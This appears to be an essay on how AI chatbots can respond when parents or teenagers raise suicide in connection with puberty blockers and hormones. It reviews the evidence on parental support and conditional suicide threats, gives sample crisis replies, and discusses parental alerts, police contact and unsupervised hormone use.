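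Bauer, Scheim and colleagues (2015), in *Intervenable factors associated with suicide risk in transgender persons*, studied the right group, though most were adults. They surveyed trans people aged 16 and over in Ontario in 2009–10, and 380 answered the questions about suicide. After adjustment for background factors such as childhood abuse and serious mental illness, 19% of those with strong parental support for their gender had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 43% of the rest. (People who hadn't told their parents counted as supported if they expected strong support.)

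Among people who had considered suicide, attempts were also less common for those with parental support (10% compared with 35%). That comparison included only 99 people, and its confidence interval ranged from a 93% lower risk to a 24% higher risk.

Another result from the same survey is a reason not to treat these figures as the effect of support. Among people who had considered suicide, those with strong support from teachers, employers or other leaders had five times the risk of an attempt. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the attempt may have prompted the support. Cause and effect could also be reversed for parents, who may find it easier to accept a child who is doing well. Supportive parents are also more likely to help their child get treatment, so researchers struggle to separate the effects of support and treatment. Most of the young patients in *Longitudinal impact of gender-affirming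 endocrine intervention on the mental health and well-being* had at least one parent who was willing to arrange care.

Other surveys have mostly had similar results. *Transforming Connections*, which describes a programme for parents, cites a Canadian survey of 1,519 trans people aged 15 to 24 in which those with supportive families reported fewer suicidal thoughts. Barras and Jones (2024), in *[He] can be supportive, but at times I feel he is ashamed*, found that parental support was associated with better quality of life among 140 young people in the UK. But *Prevalence, severity and risk factors for mental disorders*, a review of reviews, includes a study in which family acceptance was associated with fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress but not with less depression.

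The *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents* from South Africa reports "consistent evidence" that acceptance reduced suicidality. "Reduced" is too strong, because the later version of the review describes the research on psychosocial support as mainly observational and qualitative. There is still a good case for advising acceptance, since it requires little of parents, most children want it, and it is very unlikely to harm them.

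None of this shows that a parent has to agree to blockers. *Types of social support and parental acceptance among transfemale youth*, a San Francisco study, counted talking with the child about gender, showing affection and standing up for them when others mistreated them as forms of acceptance. One item asked whether parents had supported the young person's gender identity "despite feeling uncomfortable", and 62% had. A parent can do all of this while unsure about blockers. But Bauer's team measured support for the young person's gender, so a parent who offers love but refuses to discuss the subject can't take reassurance from their result.

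### When the parent's situation is different

If a parent thinks the child's suicide threat is manipulation, the model shouldn't agree just to please the parent, and it doesn't need to argue about the child's motives. It could say, "You can take this seriously without agreeing to blockers. You could ask your child what has been happening and whether they feel safe." Many parents who suspect manipulation fear that showing concern means giving in. This answer removes that dilemma because the child gets help for suicidal feelings whatever the parent decides about blockers.

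**The parent has already refused.** This parent may feel that any future harm will be their fault. The sample reply's sentence about not deciding tonight no longer applies, so the model could say, "Your decision about blockers alone doesn't determine what happens to your child, and you can reconsider it if things change." The model shouldn't congratulate the parent on refusing or urge them to reverse the decision. It should ask how the child took the news, because a child who is disappointed about not getting treatment may also feel rejected.

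Parents who refuse treatment for their child may also fear losing custody. The Manhattan Institute describes a proposed American law, the Yaeli Martinez Child Protection Act, that would stop child protection agencies from treating parents as abusive for raising a child as their birth sex. The bill would protect parents only if it passed, and laws vary by place, so the model should suggest a local family lawyer rather than offer reassurance it can't support.

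When two parents disagree about treatment, the model has heard from only one of them, and that parent may show the reply to the other or use it in a custody dispute. The model should give the same facts whichever parent asks. Developers can test this by sending the same question from a father who wants puberty blockers and a mother who opposes them, then reversing the roles. If the model makes the suicide risk sound greater to the parent who wants treatment, it is biased.

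The parents can usually agree on safety first. If they live apart, both homes need to be safer, and both parents need to know whom to call. The model could offer to draft a short message about this that doesn't mention blockers. A child who hears their parents fighting over whether the child will die may feel responsible for the conflict, so the parents should argue about it in private.

**The treatment is banned where the family lives.** Making blockers sound essential could leave the family feeling hopeless, and advice to "work through that decision with a doctor" may assume a choice they don't have. The model could say, "New patients can't get blockers where you live, but your child can still get help for distress and suicidal feelings." It should check the current law, because some bans let existing patients continue and some families can legally travel for treatment. It can explain legal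 options without describing them as life-saving. It shouldn't help anyone buy drugs illegally, but if the child is already taking drugs bought that way, a doctor needs to know, and the parent should be able to disclose it without being lectured.

### Whether consent given under fear is valid

Some parents will agree to blockers because of the suicide warning. For consent to be valid, a person normally has to understand the relevant facts, be capable of deciding and choose freely. A parent who wrongly believes that refusing blockers will probably lead to their child's death may not understand the relevant facts. Arguably, they may not be choosing freely either, because no loving parent who believed this would see refusal as an option.

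Critics of treatment make this argument forcefully. In Gender Clinic News' *Aftershock*, a caption above an interview with Leor Sapir of the Manhattan Institute calls using the suicide argument on parents "emotional extortion". Jackson suggests that the weakness of the studies on suicidality after treatment may have implications for informed consent. The problem is more serious because the parent gives permission but the child lives with the physical effects.

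The best reply is that fear alone doesn't invalidate consent. Terrified parents agree to chemotherapy for a child with leukaemia, and their consent is valid because the danger is real and the treatment is known to work. A clinician who hid the raised suicide risk among gender clinic patients to keep parents calm would leave them uninformed. If doctors refused to accept decisions from frightened parents, few parents could consent to serious treatment for their children.

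Both arguments are sound, and together they suggest that consent depends on why the parent is afraid. The parent may be responding to a fact, such as the child's suicide attempt, or to a claim that nobody can support, such as a clinician's prediction that the child will die without blockers. That prediction has the same effect on the parent's understanding even if the clinician meant well.

The clinician can usually fix the problem by correcting the claim and asking the parent again. One useful question is, "If you knew your child would be alive in ten years either way, would you still want this treatment?" A parent who says yes because their child has dreaded the changes of puberty for two years has a reason that doesn't depend on the warning. If the parent says no, they have learned that they were deciding out of fear. That doesn't mean they should refuse treatment, because they may still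 reasonably give some weight to a small and uncertain chance of preventing a death.

The same standard applies to refusal. A parent who turns down blockers because they read on a website that suicide among these young people is a myth is also badly informed.

Johan Bester, an ethicist who reviewed the HHS report, endorses its view that doctors can't ethically justify giving these drugs to minors. On that view, even fully informed consent wouldn't be enough, because parents can't authorise a treatment that doctors shouldn't offer. Australia's NHMRC leaves the choice to families and doctors. They disagree about how much risk families may accept on a child's behalf, but a person can hold either position without telling a parent that their child will die.

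A chatbot can help the parent prepare for the appointment where a doctor will ask for consent, but it can't obtain that consent or judge whether the parent has given it freely. At 14, the child may already have gone through many of puberty's changes, so the parent could ask which of the remaining changes blockers would prevent. They could also ask what the doctor expects to improve and by when, what would make the doctor stop the drug, and who will treat the child's depression in the meantime.

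## Answering a young person who threatens suicide if treatment is denied

Suppose a 15-year-old writes to a chatbot, "If my parents say no to hormones, I'm going to kill myself." The chatbot should respond to the distress, find out whether the teenager is in danger now and help them reach someone who can be with them. Discussion of hormones can wait until the teenager is safe. The chatbot doesn't have to work out whether they mean it, because the right response is the same either way.

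### What clinicians know about conditional threats

Psychiatrists call such statements conditional or contingent, because the speaker ties suicide to something that may or may not happen. In *A Date With Death*, Gutheil and Schetky (1998) discussed adult patients who said they would end their lives if, for example, therapy hadn't helped by a certain date, and advised therapists to ask what the patient is trying to communicate. The patient may be expressing unbearable pain, trying to gain some control while feeling helpless, or both. A 15-year-old, for example, may dread what is happening to their body and also hope that the threat will change their parents' minds.

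Gutheil and Schetky warn that clinicians can feel blackmailed even when the patient doesn't intend to blackmail them, because suicidal people are often too distressed to consider their effect on others. They also describe a man who said he would die by suicide if he lost a legal hearing and died before it took place. A teenager whose parents plan to decide on treatment next month may therefore be in danger well before then.

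Some evidence seems to support the view that these threats are mostly manipulation. Lambert (2002), in *Seven-Year Outcomes of Patients Evaluated for Suicidality*, followed 137 suicidal patients from an American veterans' hospital. Forty-five had threatened suicide to gain admission or later admitted exaggerating to get a bed. Lambert found no suicides among these 45 over seven years, compared with ten confirmed or strongly suspected suicides among the other 92.

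But four of the 45 made suicide attempts serious enough to need hospital care. With so few patients, zero deaths is also compatible with a true seven-year risk of up to about 8%. The result may not apply to a 15-year-old at all, because most of the patients were middle-aged men, many had nowhere to live, and asking for a hospital bed is very different from asking for hormones.

A threat can be dangerous even if the person doesn't want to die. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that people who harm themselves to get a particular response may die anyway. A teenager who has told someone has given that person a chance to help. According to Gutheil and Schetky, about 60% of people who die by suicide never tell a professional.

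### Asking about suicide, and the limits of prediction

Many adults avoid asking about suicide because they fear planting the idea. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarises a randomised trial in schools in which Gould and colleagues tested whether asking has this effect. Students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than students who didn't. Among students already at high risk, for example because of depression or an earlier attempt, those who answered the questions were less distressed than those who didn't.

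Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues combined eight studies and found that asking people about suicide had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), an earlier analysis of 13 articles, found no significant harm. Polihronis and her colleagues still want more trials with a low risk of bias before anyone rules out harm completely.

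Asking younger children about suicide repeatedly also appears to be safe. Researchers asked 192 children aged 8 to 12 about suicide weekly or monthly for a year, and those who answered more often didn't report more suicidal thoughts, according to National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*. That study had no comparison group of children who weren't asked, so Gould's trial is stronger evidence. All this research used questionnaires or interviews rather than chatbots, but there is no obvious reason a typed question would be more dangerous.

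The answers won't show whether the teenager will die by suicide. NICE's *Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from the body that advises the NHS in England, tells clinicians not to use risk scales or categories such as low, medium and high to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. It tells them to focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. The guideline covers people who have already harmed themselves, which the 15-year-old may not have done, but predicting suicide is no easier for people who haven't.

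Suicide risk ratings can be too high or too low. A British *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) puts the positive predictive value of suicide risk tools below 5%, so more than 95 in 100 warnings are false alarms. That error rate applies only to warnings, although the letter concludes that the tools are wrong more than 95% of the time. NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, a summary of newer NHS England guidance, reports that among mental health patients who died by suicide, clinicians had judged 80% to be at low risk when they last saw them.

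These ratings can still provide some information. Suppose a clinic rates 9,500 patients as low-risk and 500 as high-risk, and eight low-risk patients and two high-risk patients die by suicide within a year. The high-risk patients have almost five times the death rate, but 80% of the deaths are among low-risk patients, so a clinic that helped only its high-risk patients would miss most of the people who died.

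*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, a critique of NICE's advice, argues that NICE drew strong conclusions from very little evidence. Better risk-scoring tools may eventually be useful in clinics. But a chatbot has far less information than a clinic, so it shouldn't use a score to decide whether a teenager gets a full response.

### The order of the reply

Suicide-prevention guidance emphasises acknowledging distress, staying engaged and connecting people with support, as Goel and colleagues note. For the 15-year-old, that suggests the following order:

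1. Respond to the distress. A teenager who feels heard is more likely to answer the next question honestly, and a reply that opens with a phone number can seem like an attempt to get rid of them.
2. Ask about danger now. The chatbot should ask whether the teenager is thinking of suicide tonight, whether they have already hurt themselves and whether they might act on a plan. It doesn't need details of a method. If they have hurt themselves or might act soon, they need emergency services immediately.
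3. Connect them with a person and a local crisis service. A chatbot can't sit with a teenager, or tell whether they have stopped replying because they are asleep or because they are in danger. Young people can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call Childline on 0800 1111 in the UK, or call Kids Helpline on 1800 55 1800 in Australia.
4. Help with the next few hours. The teenager could stay near other people, move away from anything they could use to hurt themselves and decide whom to contact if the thoughts get stronger. Specialists discourage asking for a promise not to attempt suicide, and a promise wouldn't tell the teenager what to do at two in the morning.
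5. Return to hormones once the teenager is safe. Neither the parents' decision nor the drugs can resolve the danger tonight.

The evidence for short crisis-support programmes is mixed. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* includes 13 studies that measured suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Three reported reductions and five found no effect, while the rest had less clear results or compared one programme with another. A few messages from a chatbot would probably do less than an organised programme. Their main value is in connecting the teenager with people who can give more help.

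### Why the chatbot shouldn't agree or argue

A chatbot could reply, "You're right, hormones save lives, and your parents need to understand that." That would confirm the teenager's prediction that being denied treatment will lead to suicide, which is false for nearly everyone in that position. It would also make the parents' answer the moment when the teenager decides whether to act on the threat.

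Arguing about the evidence is also a mistake, because a teenager who feels disbelieved may try to prove they are serious. Gutheil and Schetky warn therapists against power struggles over suicide plans because these can prevent discussion of the underlying feelings. They think a therapist can accept a patient's pain and hopelessness without going along with the wish to die. Similarly, a chatbot can accept that being denied treatment would be devastating without agreeing that it would lead to suicide.

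The chatbot can wait to discuss the evidence, but it shouldn't hide it. If the teenager asks during the crisis whether they will die without hormones, the chatbot can say, "No, your parents' answer doesn't decide whether you live, and these feelings can ease," and then go back to asking about safety.

### A sample exchange

Suppose the teenager lives in the United States and the chatbot knows this. It could begin:

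> Thank you for telling me. It sounds like you're hurting a lot, and the thought of your parents saying no feels unbearable. I want to make sure you're safe before we talk about hormones. Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight, or have you already done anything to hurt yourself? If you've hurt yourself, or think you might, please call 911 now. You can also call or text 988 any time, and you could start with "I'm 15 and I'm thinking about suicide." Is there anyone nearby you feel safe with?

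Saying that the refusal "feels" unbearable takes the feeling seriously without confirming the prediction. The question about suicide is direct because a vague one, such as "Are you OK?", is easy to dodge. The phone numbers are in the first message in case the teenager doesn't write again. The reply also suggests an opening line because a frightened teenager may not know how to start the call.

Suppose the teenager answers that they haven't done anything and won't tonight, but can't stop thinking about it. They don't want to wake their parents, though they trust an aunt. The chatbot could continue:

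> I'm glad you told me that. You don't have to sort out hormones tonight or go through this alone. Could you call your aunt now, or text her "I'm having suicidal thoughts and I need to talk. Can you call me?" You don't have to tell her anything else. While you wait, try to stay near other people and away from anything you could use to hurt yourself. If she doesn't answer, call or text 988, and if you feel you might act on the thoughts, wake someone at home or call 911. Do you want to contact her now, or should we think of someone else?

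The text to the aunt mentions suicidal thoughts but not gender, so the teenager can get help without coming out. The reply includes a fallback in case the aunt is asleep. It also asks the teenager to choose between two ways of reaching a person, instead of asking whether they want to keep chatting.

If it is safe for the parents to know about the danger, someone, perhaps the aunt, should tell them soon, because they are most likely to be with the teenager over the next few days. The teenager also needs a prompt appointment with a doctor or therapist, even if the suicidal thoughts have eased by morning.

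### When the teenager asks whether hormones prevent suicide

Two days later, the teenager has seen a doctor, feels safer and asks, "Do hormones actually stop people killing themselves?" They now deserve a direct answer:

> Nobody knows whether hormones prevent suicide. Some studies have found fewer suicidal thoughts among young people after they start hormones, but those studies can't show whether the hormones were the reason. Almost all young people who go to gender clinics stay alive, including those who have to wait or never start hormones. So a no from your parents wouldn't mean you're going to die. Hormones might still matter to you for other reasons, and they have risks too. I can help you work out what you want to ask a doctor or say to your parents. If the suicidal thoughts come back, that's a reason to get help the same day, whatever happens with hormones. How have those thoughts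 been today?

The answer avoids saying that hormones don't work, because nobody has shown that and it could frighten a teenager who is about to start them. It says "almost all" instead of giving a suicide rate because the phrase is accurate and easier to take in, but the chatbot should provide the figures if the teenager asks. The last question is there because someone who felt safe this morning may not feel safe now.

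The answer also addresses the teenager's reasons for wanting hormones separately from the threat. A teenager who believes only a risk of death will persuade their parents has a reason to stay in crisis, or to claim to be in one. They may be more persuasive if they explain how long they have felt this way and which changes they want.

### Objections to replying this way

Some supporters of treatment will object that neutrality feels like rejection. A teenager who has heard that hormones save lives may conclude that a chatbot that won't say so is on their parents' side. Small signs of disrespect can matter a great deal to a suicidal young person. *Gender Dysphoria and Suicidal Ideation* (Day, Saunders and Matorin, 2019) describes a suicidal 14-year-old in an American emergency department who had an emotional outburst after someone used female pronouns for him.

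The chatbot can support the teenager without taking a position on the drug. It can use the name they give and say plainly that their life matters. Pronouns will rarely come up, since it addresses them as "you". Some teenagers will still be disappointed, but pretending to agree with them would do more harm if their parents then refused treatment.

Others worry that responding warmly rewards the threat. *Skepticism towards the Swedish vision zero for suicide* reports interviews with 12 psychiatrists, many of whom described patients who threatened suicide to get a hospital bed or drugs. The concern is reasonable in a hospital, where staff can provide both. A chatbot can't prescribe hormones or give parental consent, so a threat gets the teenager only attention to their distress. The chatbot can avoid rewarding threats by being just as warm when the teenager talks about a bad day without mentioning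 suicide.

The concern is stronger if the teenager asks for help writing "I'll die if you say no" to their parents. The chatbot shouldn't write that, but it could offer two messages instead. The first would say that the teenager is having suicidal thoughts and needs help now. The second, for later, would explain why the teenager wants hormones. The parents would then learn about the danger without facing an ultimatum.

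The last objection is that crisis scripts end the conversation. According to National Elf Service, young people dislike formal risk assessments and find them inflexible. Goel and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' replies were more empathetic than those of human peers but included fewer clarifying questions. A caring paragraph followed by a phone number also offers empathy without asking anything, and a teenager may well close the window after reading it.

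A chatbot should give a teenager who threatens suicide the crisis line early and keep helping until the teenager has reached a person, rather than end the conversation, as some campaigners want. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* quotes a campaigner named Garcia, who welcomed the 2025 law because, she said, a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. That would prevent some dangerous replies, but it would also prevent the chatbot from asking whether the child is safe.

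### Parental alerts and the police

A chatbot company can also contact the parents itself. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), trained staff review conversations that the company's software flags. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

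Alerts to parents don't always arrive. In October 2026 Common Sense Media published tests of more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parent accounts. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that none produced an alert during sessions of up to an hour that included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Four alerts came from accounts with longer histories. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only three hours after a parent links the accounts, but Common Sense said this didn't apply to all its test accounts. The tests don't give a reliable failure rate, but they are a good reason for a chatbot not to assume that a parent knows.

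The Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that California's Adam's Law, which will require parental alerts, takes effect in July 2027. According to a California State Senate press release, families will be able to sue if violations of the parental notice rules harm them. Companies will therefore have a reason to send an alert when in doubt.

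Most parents would want that alert, and it could save a life. But it could also reveal to a hostile parent that their child is trans. The 15-year-old's first message doesn't show whether the parents know. The family may already have discussed hormones, or the teenager may be imagining a conversation that hasn't happened.

False alarms add to the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million teenage users are in acute danger. If software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 900 teenagers in danger and nearly 10,000 who aren't. If every flag led to an alert, about 11 in 12 alerts would be false alarms, and some would expose a teenager's identity without protecting them. Human review should remove many of these, but reviewers see only part of a teenager's life.

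OpenAI says it shares only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. A good alert would therefore tell parents that their child may be at risk of suicide, that they should check on the child now, and where they can get help. It wouldn't quote the conversation or mention gender. This only partly protects the teenager's privacy, because a frightened parent may demand to read the chat.

Before encouraging a teenager to talk to their parents, a chatbot should ask what the parents know and whether telling them would be safe. NICE similarly advises staff to ask early about violence or abuse, with the person alone if appropriate, and to seek consent to involve the family as early as possible. *The Colorful Future of LLMs* (Lissak, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots could overlook the risks when encouraging young people to come out. When a boy in Afghanistan asked whether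 to tell his friends about his sexual orientation, ChatGPT didn't mention that he could face the death penalty. Companies have replaced those models, but a chatbot that routinely says "talk to your parents" could still make this kind of mistake.

If the parents might hurt the teenager or throw them out, the chatbot should suggest another relative, a school counsellor, a doctor or a child protection service. It shouldn't promise secrecy, because the company may send an alert and a crisis line may have to call for help. If the teenager might die tonight, they need emergency help even if it could reveal that they're trans. They can tell the responders, "My parents don't know I'm trans, and I'm not safe if they find out."

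Fox News' *ChatGPT may alert police on suicidal teens* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it "very reasonable" to contact the authorities when a young person is seriously suicidal and the company can't reach the parents. For a teenager who is alone, that may be the only way to get help in time. But many of the Swedish psychiatrists feared that patients who expect compulsory care will avoid seeking help, and one thought they would stop telling the truth. A teenager whose chat led to a police visit may react the same way. Companies should therefore contact the police only when a life is in immediate danger, and tell users in advance that they might.

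### Hormones taken without supervision

The teenager might say that they will buy hormones online if their parents refuse, or that they have already started. Cass has noted that some NHS patients already take medication from elsewhere, so a chatbot should be prepared for this. It shouldn't recommend a seller, dose or schedule, because it can't check what the product contains or examine the teenager. But if it refuses to discuss the subject, a teenager who is already taking something will probably go back to wherever they got their instructions.

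The chatbot can explain why a doctor needs to know. Oestrogen can cause blood clots, and testosterone can raise the number of red blood cells too far. Chest pain, sudden breathlessness or a painful, swollen leg needs emergency care. For anything less urgent, the chatbot could say:

> I can't help with doses or where to buy hormones, but I can help you get checked. A doctor or pharmacist needs to know what you've taken, how much and when you started, and you can show them the packet. They also need to know about the suicidal thoughts, especially if they've changed since you started. If you're worried about your parents finding out, you can start by asking what the doctor would have to tell them.

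The question about mood matters because the teenager may expect hormones to help and blame themselves if they feel worse. Day and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who took prescribed testosterone for 30 days and stopped because he was unsure about wanting to be male. He associated that time with more sadness and confusion, and he was still suicidal when he reached the emergency department, although his parents supported his transition. One case can't show that testosterone caused any of this. But a teenager with supportive parents and access to hormones may still be suicidal, so a chatbot should ask about safety even when the parents have agreed to treatment.
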